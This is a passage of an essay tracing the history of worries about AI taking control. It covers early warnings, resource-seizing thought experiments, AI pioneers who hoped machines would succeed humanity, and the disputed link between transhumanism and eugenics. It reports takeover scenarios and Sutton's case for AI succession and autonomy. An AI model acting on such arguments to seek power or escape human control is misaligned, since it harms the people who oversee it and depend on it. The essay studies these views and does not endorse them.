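| Stanisław Lem, 1964 | People let a machine they don't understand govern them | None known | Independent |
| Ed Fredkin, 1979 | Nobody can switch off a far more intelligent machine | None known | Independent |
| Marvin Minsky, 1984 | Self-improving programs put their goals before ours | Wrote about a story by Vinge | Partly dependent |
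| Minsky's Riemann example, undated | A machine seizes resources to solve a problem | Known only through other people | Unknown |
| Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni, 1994 | Software does damage while following orders | None known | Independent, for a narrower worry |
| Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, 1995 | Success in AI might turn out badly | None known | Independent, but only a question |
| Bill Joy, 2000 | Self-replicating technology displaces or destroys us | Kurzweil, Moravec, Drexler | Dependent |
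| Bill Hibbard, 2001 | Superintelligent machines have the wrong values | Argued with Yudkowsky later | Unknown |
| AAAI panel, 2008–09 | Loss of control, which most members doubted | Responded partly to talk of a singularity | Dependent |
| Salvador Pueyo, 2018 | Superintelligence serves markets, not people | Cites Yudkowsky and Bostrom | Partly dependent |
| Geoffrey Hinton, 2023 | Digital minds surpass ours and take control | Had discussed the subject with Bostrom | Partly dependent |
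| Yoshua Bengio, 2023 | People lose control of AI with harmful goals | Had read Russell | Partly dependent |

### Butler's letter and the year 1966

Butler was a 27-year-old sheep farmer in New Zealand when he sent *Darwin Among the Machines* to *The Press*, a Christchurch newspaper, under the name Cellarius. Charles Darwin had published *On the Origin of Species* less than four years earlier. Butler argued that machines were developing much faster than animals or plants had, and that their usefulness to people played the role of natural selection. He predicted that we would in time be to them "what the horse and the dog are to man". He expected them to treat us kindly, because they would need people to feed them, repair them and build new ones.

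Butler then called for "war to the death" against every machine. He wrote that if people said this was impossible, it only proved they were already slaves.

Butler's letter is partly a joke, with a passage about steam engines courting, and it describes people coming to depend on machines rather than being attacked by them. But dependence is also a serious worry, and it does not require a very intelligent machine. In 1964 the journalist Gilbert Burck warned of AI tempting people to give up responsibility for important decisions, "including moral and social ones", according to Fortune's *Researchers in 1964 were already warning about the risks of AI* (2024). Butler developed his letter's ideas in *Erewhon*, according to a later article in The Press, and Turing mentioned that novel in 1951. So although Butler reached the worry independently, Turing's version was not entirely independent of his.

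Two more writers made a similar case in 1966. Luke Muehlhauser's timeline, which he posted as lukeprog, pairs D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* with a non-fiction work by Cade. In the novel, the United States and the Soviet Union race to build superintelligent computers, and one of the machines takes over the planet. Cade reasoned that a country with such a machine would have to give it full information to get good decisions, and would end up surrendering control to it. He thought somebody would build one anyway, because countries without one would be at the mercy of those that had one. Both men were living through the Cold War arms race, which may have been enough to lead them to the same conclusion.

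### Cases from outside the English-speaking world

By the end of Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, the robots have killed everyone except one man. Čapek could clearly imagine the danger, but the play doesn't show that he thought it likely.

Lem is a better test because *Summa Technologiae* (1964) is a work of argument. He considered letting a "black box", a machine whose workings nobody can follow, regulate a whole society, and discussed the dangers of what he called electrocracy. Lem had read Wiener, so he was building on earlier work. But he and the Californians are unlikely to have borrowed from each other, because he lived in communist Poland and the book had no complete English translation until 2013.

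Pueyo's starting point did come from the networks. He took the choice between friendly and hostile superintelligence from Yudkowsky and Bostrom, then objected that they treated a political problem as a technical one. In his thought experiment, engineers have already solved alignment, and superintelligent systems run companies in an economy with very few rules. He wrote the earnings that companies keep as

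RE = F − wL − (i + δ)K − g

where F is output, wL is wages, iK is payments to the owners of capital, δK is wear and tear, and g is net tax. Companies that keep more of their earnings grow faster and displace the rest. Competition therefore pushes wages down, possibly to nothing if machines do all the work. It also pushes down payments to owners, because a company that pays no owners can outgrow one that does.

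This can happen without anyone programming a machine to harm people, and the rich do not escape it. Pueyo built the argument from economics and ecology. It depends heavily on governments not intervening, but it does not require a machine to misunderstand its instructions.

### Minsky's machine

In the Riemann example, someone asks a machine to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, and the machine turns the solar system into computers to help with the proof. *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe*, a page on the AI Alignment Forum, says only that the idea "possibly originates" with Minsky, and gives no date.

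Drexler (2015), in *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, recalled a very similar example from a conversation in about 1990 with Minsky, who chaired his doctoral committee. Minsky remarked that for a baby, learning language is a subgoal of getting a drink of water. In the same way, converting the resources of the universe into computers could be a subgoal of a machine that was trying to play perfect chess. More computing power helps with almost any hard problem, and a goal such as perfect chess does not specify when to stop acquiring it. This explains why a machine with no ill will could destroy everything, an explanation that the Extropians' discussion of September 1996 mostly lacked.

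By 1990 Minsky was in close contact with Drexler, the founder of the Foresight Institute, so he fails the test of having no transhumanist contacts. But according to Drexler, the idea passed from Minsky to him, and a record of contact cannot show who borrowed from whom. In a 2018 talk, *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler said that Minsky had told him to write up his thoughts on AI safety and that he had put it off for decades. Drexler also dated his own concern about AI to around 1977.

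The firmest dated evidence is Minsky's 1984 epilogue to *True Names*. Besides the risk of misunderstood wishes, he described an "ultimate risk" from programs that make themselves more powerful, where "the slightest accident of careless design" would be enough for the machines to put their goals ahead of ours. All his examples came from fiction, including *Colossus*, the computer HAL from *2001: A Space Odyssey* and Vinge's own story. The grade of "partly dependent" may be harsh, because Minsky had already written in 1966 that self-improving programs would begin "a rapid evolutionary process". But Good's paper on ultraintelligent machines had come out a year earlier, and Minsky may have read it.

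### A first law for software

In *The First Law of Robotics* (1994), Weld and Etzioni worried about much more modest machines. They imagined telling a program to free some disk space and finding that it had deleted irreplaceable files without backing them up. They took the idea that avoiding harm comes before obeying orders from Isaac Asimov's fictional robots, and tried to make it precise enough for a planner, a program that works out a series of actions to reach a goal.

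Their "dont-disturb" rule protects some condition C at every step. Let W₀ be the state of the world at the start and Wⱼ its state after action j. The rule requires that

if C is true in W₀, then C is true in every Wⱼ.

So the agent must not cause new violations, but it need not repair old ones. A weaker "restore" rule lets the agent violate C temporarily if it restores C by the end, as when it decompresses a file and then recompresses it. Dont-disturb rules take priority over the user's orders, which take priority over restore rules.

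Suppose a dont-disturb rule protects every file that has no backup. Before the planner adds a deletion to its plan, it checks whether the deletion would break the rule. If so, it can copy the file to tape first or look for another way to free up space. If it finds no safe plan, it refuses the order.

Weld and Etzioni assumed that the agent knew the initial state of the world completely, that nothing else changed it and that every action had a predictable result. Few real computers work in such conditions, and Weld and Etzioni offered the method as "a call to arms" rather than a solution. They drew mostly on research into planning, and their university, the US Navy and the National Science Foundation funded them.

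This is good evidence that researchers could arrive at the problem of harmful side effects without help from transhumanists, but it is no evidence that they would go on to fear superintelligence. Etzioni later became one of the best-known critics of that fear.

### From a novel to a conference panel

The last section of Russell and Norvig's 1995 textbook was called "What If We Do Succeed?" In *Human Compatible*, Russell explains that the idea came from David Lodge's comic novel *Small World*, in which a young scholar asks a panel of quarrelling literary theorists what follows if everyone agrees with them. Russell had decided to read some of Lodge's books because his parents had sold Lodge their house in Birmingham. He thought someone should ask AI researchers a similar question. The textbook section mentioned good and bad outcomes and reached no firm conclusion.

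Russell became convinced only by 2013 that this might be the most important question facing humanity. He recalls that the people taking it seriously in 2010 were "mostly outsiders rather than mainstream AI researchers". He and Norvig had cited one of them, Yudkowsky, in the third edition of their textbook. Russell came to the question independently, but these outsiders probably influenced his later conviction.

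In "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", Joy traced his unease to a conversation with Kurzweil in a hotel bar in 1998, after which he read part of Kurzweil's next book and then one by Moravec. He had also spoken at a Foresight Institute conference on nanotechnology in 1989. He relied on transhumanists for the forecast but rejected their hopes and called for people to give up the most dangerous research, much as Butler had.

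Hibbard, who wrote software for visualising weather data at the University of Wisconsin, proposed in 2001 that superintelligent machines should learn to value human happiness. His later quarrels with Yudkowsky are well documented, but they do not show where he got the worry. He emphasised politics and regulation more than Yudkowsky did. He showed a similar concern in 2017 and 2018 on his notes page, *The Reductionist Apocalypse*, where he wrote about AI in social media advertising and voice surveillance in China.

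The AAAI, the main American association of AI researchers, convened its panel under its president, Eric Horvitz, who thought the profession had to respond to public talk of superintelligent machines. According to Pueyo, the panel seems to have assumed that AI would eventually reach human level. Its members were more sceptical about an intelligence explosion, though some recommended further research on it. They also wanted AI researchers to take a leading role in the ethical and legal questions and "not leave it to others!" The transhumanists were partly responsible for the meeting taking place, but they clearly did not determine its conclusions.

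### By 2023 the arguments were everywhere

Hinton left Google in May 2023 so he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. He said that while trying to design computers that used much less energy, more like brains, he had come to think digital systems had a decisive advantage. Thousands of copies of a model can each learn something different and then share it all at once, which people cannot do. He was also impressed that a language model could explain why a joke was funny. He had thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did.

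Bengio gives a similar account. He had heard the arguments for years but did not take them very seriously until ChatGPT made him think that human-level AI might be much closer than he had supposed.

A sceptic can reply that neither man discovered anything. Pueyo's chronology of how the idea of superintelligence spread already had many entries by August 2015. It includes Bostrom's bestseller, warnings from Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Bill Gates, answers from 192 prominent thinkers to a question about thinking machines, and a special issue of *Science*. By 2023 a leading AI researcher could hardly have avoided the arguments.

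The records of both men support the sceptic. Hinton talked to Bostrom at a meeting in London in 2015, where Hinton said he expected such machines no sooner than 2070. Hinton's point about copies sharing what they learn was in Bostrom's 1998 paper, though Hinton seems to have reached it through his own work on hardware. Bengio had praised Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) as "essential reading". In the book's opening pages, the computer scientist Judea Pearl calls himself "a convert" to Russell's concerns and contrasts Russell with "outside alarmists and futurists". Russell converted Pearl as an insider, but outsiders had kept the subject going before then.

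The sceptic is right that the converts of 2023 are poor evidence of independent discovery, since they had heard the argument about control well before they acted on it. But they changed their minds because they came to expect very capable machines sooner, and they based that judgment on systems they understood far better than most transhumanists did.

The sceptic's reply does not affect the older cases, but few of them describe the modern worry. Outside fiction, only Fredkin and Cade clearly argued, without known transhumanist contacts, that people would lose control to machines much more intelligent than themselves.

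### The people who did not worry

Any list like this one also has a selection problem, because people search old books for warnings more often than for reassurance. A poll of AI researchers from before the transhumanist networks existed is better evidence. In 1973, the British AI pioneer Donald Michie reported on a survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence. It included a question about the risk of intelligent machines eventually taking over human affairs. About half of those who answered called the risk negligible, most of the others called it substantial, and a few chose "overwhelming".

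This suggests that the worry was fairly common among specialists fifteen years before *Extropy*, even if hardly any of them published on it. It also makes it seem more likely that the pioneers whose silence Bostrom noticed had kept quiet about the danger than that they had failed to imagine it. The survey cannot show that the respondents formed their views independently of one another, or of Good and Turing, with whom Michie had worked at Bletchley Park. The respondents also needed much less conviction to tick "substantial" on a form than Fredkin did to keep raising the subject with colleagues who found it annoying.

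## AI pioneers who were transhumanists themselves

Some leading AI researchers held transhumanist views themselves, and published them in *Scientific American* and with Harvard University Press. Sorting people by their transhumanist contacts overlooks this, because it assumes that transhumanists and AI researchers were mostly different people. Defenders of the scientific account make the same assumption when they present the worry about AI as respectable computer science that didn't need the Extropians, and so do critics who treat transhumanism as something peculiar that the safety movement brought in from outside.

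| Researcher | Main position | Known in AI for | Link to organised transhumanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Shannon | Bell Labs, then MIT | Information theory; co-wrote the proposal for the Dartmouth workshop | None known |
| Ray Solomonoff | Oxbridge Research, a small company | A mathematical theory of prediction; attended the Dartmouth workshop | None known |
| Marvin Minsky | MIT | Co-founding its AI laboratory; an early neural-network machine | Adviser to the Extropy Institute and to Alcor, which freezes the dead |
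| Hans Moravec | Carnegie Mellon | Robots that find their own way around | Wrote for *Extropy* and for the first Extropian conference |
| Ray Kurzweil | Inventor; at Google from 2012 | Machines that read printed text aloud | Alcor member; helped start the Singularity Summit in 2006 |
| Richard Sutton | University of Alberta | Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards | None known |

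### Robots as children

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec predicted a "postbiological" world in which the human race has been "usurped by its own artificial progeny". An article adapted from the book, *After Life* (Moravec, 1989), estimated how soon computers would be powerful enough to match the human brain. The retina sends about a million signals to the brain ten times a second, and a computer needs at least 100 instructions to work out each one, so the retina does the work of a billion instructions per second. The whole brain has 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina but 100,000 times its volume. Moravec compromised between the two ratios by multiplying the retina's figure by 10,000, which gave ten trillion instructions per second for the whole brain.

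Hans Moravec calculated that computing had become 1,000 times cheaper every twenty years. He predicted that if this continued, a supercomputer would match the brain soon after 2009 and a personal computer would do so by about 2029. By 2017, graphics cards for home computers could do roughly ten trillion calculations a second, which was his estimate for the brain, so his hardware forecast was, if anything, too cautious. His estimate for the brain is much less certain.

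Moravec's main regret about machines overtaking humans was that he might miss the fun. He wrote that a long life would lose much of its point if we spent it listening to ultra-intelligent machines describe their discoveries in baby talk. He wanted people to join the machines as equals. He thought genetic engineering would not be enough, because protein is a poor material for life in space and neurons are slow, so he favoured moving human minds into machines.

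Moravec thought about how to make a household robot behave. It would treat the word "good" as a sign of success and "bad" as a sign of trouble, and learn to avoid whatever usually came before trouble. He saw that warnings could grow into a phobia, or rewards into an addiction. He also suggested that a robot able to model other minds could treat their distress as trouble, which would teach it to be kind. This small alignment proposal resembles the later practice of training chatbots on people's ratings.

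Moravec seems to have worried much less about the robots' more intelligent descendants. Platt reported in *Superhumanism*, a profile for *Wired*, that Moravec expected robots to match us by 2040 and then displace us, but was untroubled because he thought they would love us. *Mind Children* nevertheless caused a lot of consternation, according to Elon University's archive of predictions about technology.

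Moravec was active in both robotics and transhumanism. In March 1993 *Extropy* printed his *Pigs in Cyberspace*, which argued that humans are badly equipped for space and that it will belong to machines. His *The Age of Robots* appeared the following year in the proceedings of the first Extropian conference, edited by Max More. NASA's report archive holds another of his papers from the period, *The Universal Robot*. Vinge and Bostrom both relied on his hardware figures, so some of the ideas on the transhumanists' lists came from a robotics laboratory.

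Minsky (1994) took up Moravec's phrase in *Scientific American*, answering the title question of *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* with "Yes, but they will be our children." He began with the human lifespan, which medicine had never extended much beyond 115 years. Surgeons could replace worn-out organs, he argued, but a transplanted brain would make someone a different person, so engineers would have to copy the brain's working parts using nanotechnology.

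He also thought that living longer would not be enough if we kept our present brains. Experiments suggested that people can learn and retain no more than about two bits a second. At that rate, someone who learned for twelve hours a day for a century would acquire about three billion bits, less than a compact disc held in 1994. A replacement brain might think a million times faster, so half a minute would seem as long as a year.

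Minsky raised the idea of much longer lives with several audiences, and at least three quarters of the people seemed to feel that lives were already too long. His scientist friends said they could use many centuries. The poll was very informal, and his friends may not have been typical scientists, but it is a hint that transhumanist hopes were more common among researchers than among the public. The public's answer worried Minsky, who wondered whether people so resigned to dying might be dangerous because they felt they had little to lose.

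Ten years earlier, in his afterword to "True Names", Minsky had warned of machines that put their own goals first. The only warning in the 1994 essay is to take care with anything that can reproduce. The essay also gives a reason for the change in tone. Minsky saw little sense in thinking of people and machines as "us" and "them", and if people become the machines, there is no separate group to control.

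That works for a person who replaces their own brain piece by piece. But a machine built from scratch doesn't continue anyone's life, and it could have goals no human ever had. Minsky wrote about both possibilities and hardly distinguished them. He may never have been very attached to human control. In a 1966 passage quoted in organism.earth's *The Mind of the Machine*, he wondered whether we could keep control of superior machines, "assuming that we would want to".

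Kurzweil popularized similar hopes. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he predicted that machines would match human intelligence by 2029, that people would merge with them, and that the singularity would follow in 2045. Unlike Minsky's essay, the book has a long chapter on the dangers. Still, Kurzweil opposed the broad ban on dangerous research that Bill Joy had called for after a conversation with Kurzweil. His standing in the field came more from inventions than from research, so he is a weaker example of an AI pioneer than Minsky or Moravec.

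### Sutton and the inevitable succession

These hopes did not end with Minsky's generation. Sutton did much to create reinforcement learning, which companies now use to train chatbots, and shared the 2024 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for it. In September 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that "succession to digital intelligence or augmented humans is inevitable", and gave an argument in four steps:

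1. No government or organisation speaks for all of humanity, and people do not agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

Someone who fears AI could accept nearly all of this. The first step is too weak for Sutton's argument, because countries that agree on little else have signed treaties limiting nuclear weapons. Turing also left the fourth step unexplained in 1951. The cleverest humans do not usually end up in charge, though a much larger gap in intelligence might matter more.

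Sutton differs from the people who fear AI mainly in how he feels about the conclusion. He places the change among the great stages of the universe: dust formed stars, stars made planets, life arose on planets, and living things are now designing other minds. He thinks we should be proud of this. He says we can choose whether to regard the machines as our offspring or as strangers.

Patel objected that kinship is not much comfort, since the Nazis were human too and we would not want to hand them power. Sutton replied that most people have never had any say over nuclear weapons or governments, and called the present state of the world "pretty bad". Patel then suggested teaching AI good values, such as honesty, as parents teach children. Sutton asked whether there are any values that everyone shares, but he accepted that general principles might help and added that change should be voluntary.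 That is hard to reconcile with the rest of his argument, because if the succession is inevitable, people cannot refuse it.

In the interview, Sutton also raised a safety worry, though on behalf of the machines. He imagined an AI that sends out copies of itself to learn and then absorbs what they have learned. The new material might contain viruses or "hidden goals" that could warp or destroy the AI. A person who relies on an AI has much the same reason to worry about its hidden goals.

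The abstract of Sutton's talk *The future of AI*, given at a mathematics institute in Los Angeles, opposes "centralized control based on fear/safety" and favours decentralised cooperation. *Experience beats knowledge*, an NUS News report on a talk he gave in Singapore, says he fears that central authorities would abuse their power. According to Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he argued at a 2023 event in Toronto that granting advanced AI autonomy may one day be desirable, and even necessary.

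Sutton is still trying to build such machines. In July 2026 he left Keen, games programmer John Carmack's company, to start a laboratory, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*. It aims to build an AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses. That same month, at a conference in China, he suggested that people might someday have their minds rebuilt digitally after death, according to Sina News' *图灵奖获得者萨顿：AI如何理解死亡* (2026). This was one of the Extropians' most distinctive hopes.

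### Two doubtful cases

The quotation that makes Claude Shannon look like an enthusiast for human replacement joins two remarks he made separately. In the usual version, he visualises a time when we will be to robots what dogs are to humans, and adds that he is rooting for the machines. In the original interview, printed in *Profile of Claude Shannon* (Liversidge, 1987), he said "I am rooting for machines" when Liversidge asked whether the growing strength of chess computers depressed him. He made the remark about dogs later, when asked whether he could imagine being friends with a robot.

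Shannon's two answers had become a single quotation by 1 March 2001, within a week of his death, when Fehlinger (2001) forwarded *A sentiment from the late Claude Shannon, via Omni Magazine* to the Extropians' list. TechRadar's *Quote of the day by tech pioneer Claude Shannon* has since presented the combined quotation as a warning about superintelligent AI, which is nearly the opposite of how he felt.

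Shannon made a harsher remark in 1984, when he wrote that meeting his goals for AI could begin the phase-out of the "stupid, entropy-increasing, and militant human race" in favour of the computer. His biographers, Jimmy Soni and Rob Goodman, think he was half joking. *The Man-Machines*, a chapter in their biography, lists the goals he set for 2001: a world chess champion, a poem in the *New Yorker*, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and a program that picked stocks well. A computer beat the chess champion in 1997, and computers now do most of the world's stock trading.

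Shannon was more reassuring in 1989. In *Profile of Claude Shannon, Inventor of Information Theory*, John Horgan recalls Shannon telling him that year that he wasn't worried about machines taking over, because "so long as we build them, they won't take over". This is a poor answer to I. J. Good, whose intelligence explosion begins when machines start building other machines. Shannon clearly liked machines and wasn't afraid of them, but his scattered remarks don't amount to a transhumanist programme.

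Solomonoff's case is different, because he predicted runaway progress without suggesting that machines should succeed us. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, imagined machines that could do the work of computer scientists. Let *c* be the size of the computer science community, counting machines, with *c* = 1 at the start. Let *x* be the computing power that a dollar buys, also 1 at the start, and let R measure yearly spending on the machines. Then

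dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

The first equation means that spending adds artificial scientists, and adds them faster as computers get cheaper. The second means that a larger community makes computer prices fall faster. Solomonoff chose A so that with *c* fixed at 1, computer costs would halve every four years, as they were doing then. Together the equations make *c* infinite within a finite time. If each year's spending would buy a tenth of the original community's capacity at starting prices, *c* becomes infinite in about 11 years.

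Solomonoff knew that an infinite answer usually means the equations no longer apply, but he still thought a hundredfold increase in those 11 years was very likely. Notes to the online text put this stage between 2022 and 2076. He had estimated how fast Good's intelligence explosion would happen, though he did not mention Good.

He worried about "future shock", and asked readers to imagine relativity, aeroplanes, fusion bombs, lasers and computers all arriving in one year. People had handled nuclear energy badly even with decades to think about it. As a remedy, he proposed having the machines explain each new technology, and he thought people would be foolish to use any they could not understand.

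Solomonoff also wanted machines to predict the results of social policies. A published prediction can make itself come true, so a machine might have to choose between a prediction that would hurt many people and one that would hurt nobody. For such cases he proposed "ethical guidelines" or a human intermediary. He worried about what people would do with the machines' work, but did not discuss whether the machines might refuse to cooperate. AI safety inherited his theory of prediction, which Shane Legg used in defining machine intelligence, but did not inherit from him a wish for machine successors to humanity.

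### Trouble for both accounts

Defenders of the scientific account who cite Minsky's 1984 warning also have to acknowledge the hopes he expressed in 1994. Anyone who says that transhumanism was alien to serious AI research has to explain why Minsky, a founder of MIT's AI laboratory, advised the Extropy Institute. They can consistently argue that his warning was right and his hopes were wrong, but not that such hopes belonged only to people outside AI research.

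The subculture account has a different difficulty. Moravec, Minsky in 1994 and Sutton all expected machines to surpass us, and mostly welcomed the prospect. If transhumanism were enough to produce AI safety, they should have been among its founders. The young Yudkowsky shared their outlook, and he turned to safety only as he stopped assuming that a superintelligent machine would deserve our trust. Transhumanism helped put superintelligence on the agenda, but these pioneers were more often confident than cautious about it.

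Gebru and Torres have a stronger case, because their paper is mainly about the wish to build general AI, and Moravec and Sutton fit that argument well. But the overlap weakens Gebru's suggestion that the ambition came from the movements and the methods from the scientists. Minsky was already an AI scientist when he wrote about machines superior to humans in 1966, more than twenty years before *Extropy*.

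None of this shows that most AI researchers were transhumanists. People remember these six partly because they made striking statements about the future, and only three of them had known ties to the organised movement. A 1990s survey, asking ordinary AI researchers whether they hoped to live for centuries or would welcome machine successors, would be much better evidence.

Another reply is that eminent scientists often hold odd views outside their own subject. Isaac Newton practised alchemy, and the chemist Linus Pauling promoted huge doses of vitamin C, but their views don't make physics or chemistry suspect. This reply works well for Minsky's views on ageing and nanotechnology, which he had no special training to judge, but badly for predictions about what computers could learn to do, which he, Moravec and Sutton studied.

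Whether machines would make good heirs is a moral question, and skill at programming does not settle it. Technical skill does not settle some of the warnings either. Turing's expectation that machines would take control was partly a claim about power, a subject on which he was no more expert than Sutton. A reader who dismisses the hopes for machine successors as amateur philosophy should therefore give the warnings no extra weight because a famous mathematician made them.

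## How strong is the link to eugenics?

The charge of descent from eugenics is the most damaging part of the ideology account. Most people would think worse of a field if its ideas came from a campaign to stop "unfit" people having children, while few would if science-fiction enthusiasts had started it. The charge applies to AI safety only if something passed from the eugenicists to the transhumanists, and then from the transhumanists to people working on safety.

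The second step is well documented for the early years. In *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, Beard and Torres divide research on existential risk into three waves and describe the first as explicitly transhumanist and techno-utopian. Torres is not a neutral source, but Bostrom's 2002 paper supports the description, since it counts permanently failing to become posthuman as a disaster. The first step is harder to establish. The evidence for it concerns a person, a doctrine, a concept and some attitudes, and is much stronger for some of these than for others.

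### Julian Huxley and his word

Mad in America's *The Sinister Return of Eugenics in the Age of Big Tech* (2022) asserts that a "direct line" connects early eugenics with present-day transhumanism, most clearly through Julian Huxley. Huxley, a British evolutionary biologist and the first head of UNESCO, was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962.

The fullest account of this connection is the historian Dunér's *Julian Huxley, Evolutionism and the History of Transhumanism* (2025). In the 1920s Huxley supported segregating and sterilising people whom doctors called feeble-minded. By the 1930s he was criticising other eugenicists for their prejudices about race and class. He wanted governments to give everyone decent food and schooling first, partly because hereditary differences would then be easier to see. In *Eugenics and Society*, a 1936 lecture to the Eugenics Society,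 he expected many people to defend Germany's new eugenic measures, though some were "crude and unscientific". He thought the measures would harm human heredity if they led to overpopulation and war.

The word "transhumanism" has a strong link to eugenics, because Huxley still supported eugenics when he chose it. He did so in a private note of February 1951, six years before the essay usually credited with introducing the word. He took it from a T. S. Eliot play in which a character speaks of people being "transhumanised". A French engineer, Jean Coutrot, had already used *transhumanisme* in 1937 for something rather different. Huxley became president of the Eugenics Society after writing the note, and he was still lecturing on eugenics eleven years after it, in *Eugenics in evolutionary perspective* (Huxley, 1962).

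The link between Huxley and the Extropians is much weaker. Dunér found these traces of his influence:

| Date | Writer or publication | Connection with Huxley |
|---|---|---|
| 1965 | D. S. Halacy, in a book on cyborgs | Recommends Huxley's idea of the transhuman |
| 1967 | Abraham Maslow, psychologist | Tells a colleague that he finds Huxley's word useful |
| 1972 | Robert Ettinger, who promoted freezing the dead | Writes of "transhumanity", but later cannot remember where he met the word |
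| Around 1970 | F. M. Esfandiary, a futurist in New York | Uses "transhuman"; his reading lists include Halacy and Maslow |
| 1990 | Max More, in *Extropy* | Recommends a book that mentions Huxley's "trans-humans" |
| 1991 | *Extropy*'s list of new words | Credits Huxley with "transhuman" and More with "transhumanism" |
| 1993 | A later list in *Extropy* | Credits nobody with "transhuman" |

More has said that Huxley's use of the word was discovered only years after the modern movement had coined it independently. That is hard to reconcile with the 1991 list, although Dunér accepts that More may have reinvented the word. The editors may have dropped Huxley's name because eugenics embarrassed them, or because they did not realise how much he had written about changing human biology. They may also have disliked citing the past because they saw themselves as belonging to the future.

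Huxley and the Extropians also disagreed about politics. Huxley wanted scientists to plan society and was interested in the species as a whole, while the Extropians distrusted any central plan. Both believed that humans are unfinished and should direct their own evolution. Dunér thinks the wider trends would probably have continued even if Huxley had never coined the word "transhumanism", which suggests that his influence made little difference to them. Huxley never wrote directly about merging people with machines, and there is no sign that anyone learned to fear AI from him.

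Transhumanists have not been very forthcoming about Julian Huxley. In *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, Bostrom (2005) condemns the eugenics programmes and soon afterwards introduces Huxley as a distinguished biologist who helped to found the World Wildlife Fund, but does not mention there that he led the Eugenics Society. The omission makes transhumanism look further from eugenics than it was. Still, UNESCO and the World Wildlife Fund owe much more to Huxley than the Extropians did, and hardly anyone considers wildlife conservation a eugenic project.

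### Choice and coercion

The transhumanists' main reply, which appears in Bostrom's history, is that they want to make enhancement safely available and let people decide for themselves. By contrast, American officials forcibly sterilised about 64,000 people between 1907 and 1963, and the Nazis murdered millions whom they considered inferior.

The philosopher Julian Savulescu's principle of "procreative beneficence" is a good example. Suppose a couple having fertility treatment must choose between two embryos that are identical, except that one has a gene predisposing it to asthma. Savulescu thinks they should choose the embryo without the gene. He also thinks that others may try to persuade them to do so but may not force them.

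Some philosophers, notably Nicholas Agar, have defended this kind of view under the name "liberal eugenics", so the label is not just an insult, though many transhumanists reject it. In *Apology for an Old Email* (2023), Bostrom wrote that he did not support eugenics "as the term is commonly understood", but favoured wide parental choice, including over some genetic enhancements.

The difference between coercion and choice matters a great deal morally. A woman whom the state sterilises loses the chance to have children she may have wanted, while a couple can refuse embryo screening. But this difference does not separate the old eugenics from the new as neatly as transhumanists suggest. In 1931 Huxley and H. G. Wells wrote that certain people could be "bribed or otherwise persuaded to accept voluntary sterilization". Huxley later promoted voluntary artificial insemination from selected donors.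 As Dunér reports, the historian Diane Paul has argued that both defenders and critics of enhancement dwell on the brutal state programmes and so neglect the earlier projects that most resemble present ones.

Free choices can also have effects that nobody chose. If nearly all parents screen out a disability, the people who still have it may find less support and understanding. Free choice is therefore a better defence against the charge of cruelty than against the charge of ranking human lives.

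Bostrom has not always relied on individual choice. *The future of human evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) argued that under certain conditions only a "globally coordinated policy to control human evolution" could prevent disaster. This sounds like Huxley, but the old eugenicists worried that evolution would make people less intelligent, whereas Bostrom worried that it might keep producing intelligent forms of organisation while eliminating every kind of being we care about. His proposal would still let someone control which future minds can multiply, so it needs a better defence than an appeal to parents' freedom.

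Several early writers on AI risk believed in liberal eugenics, but the doctrine has little to do with most work on AI safety. Researchers can study deception in language models, for example, without holding any view on eugenics. The closest connection is probably Yudkowsky's suggestion that people should halt AI development and try to make some humans more intelligent, so that they can solve the alignment problem.

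### Intelligence as a single number

According to Silva and Oduro, the TESCREAL movements rely on the first eugenicists' conceptions of IQ and intelligence. The history behind this is sound. Francis Galton argued in 1869 that exceptional ability runs in families, and in 1883 he coined the word "eugenics". In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in others. He explained this by a single factor, general intelligence, which psychologists call *g*. In 1912 he and a colleague imagined requiring a minimum score for the right to have children.

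Alfred Binet designed his intelligence test in Paris to find children who needed extra help at school. Lewis Terman, a Stanford psychologist, adapted it in 1916 and hoped it would help reduce the number of children born to "feeble-minded" parents. Malcolm Harris's *Palo Alto* describes this history and the eugenics of Stanford's first president, David Starr Jordan. It also covers William Shockley, the Stanford professor and co-inventor of the transistor who later proposed paying people with low IQs to be sterilised. A reading list from the research institute Data & Society includes both Harris's book and Gebru and Torres's paper.

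Harris shows that eugenics was close to the centre of Silicon Valley's early history. That is a reason to look for its influence on people who worked there later, but working in the same place is not evidence of that influence. Yudkowsky's institute began in Atlanta and moved to California only in 2005.

A stronger argument concerns what AI researchers mean by intelligence. The best-known formal definition comes from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who in 2007 defined the intelligence of a program π as

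Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

where the sum covers every computable environment μ that the program might face. V(π, μ) is the reward that the program can expect to collect there. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest description of the environment, so simple environments count for more: one that takes 10 bits to describe has twice the weight of one that takes 11. Nobody can calculate the total exactly, because no program can work out K for every environment.

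Legg and Hutter reviewed psychologists' tests and definitions before proposing their own, so they did learn something from the IQ tradition. Like IQ, their measure puts very different abilities on a single scale. But Spearman's *g* comes from correlations among many people's scores, so it cannot be found by testing one person. Legg and Hutter's measure applies to a single program and does not involve heredity. Its weights come from Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which does not draw on Spearman's work.

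"Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", a 2023 Microsoft paper, borrowed more directly. It took its working definition of intelligence from a statement that 52 psychologists signed in 1994, during the dispute over *The Bell Curve*, a bestseller about IQ, class and race. The borrowed passage is about reasoning, planning and learning, but elsewhere the statement set out differences in average IQ between racial groups. The Microsoft team was studying what a new model could do, so this documented borrowing counts against AI research in general more than against AI safety.

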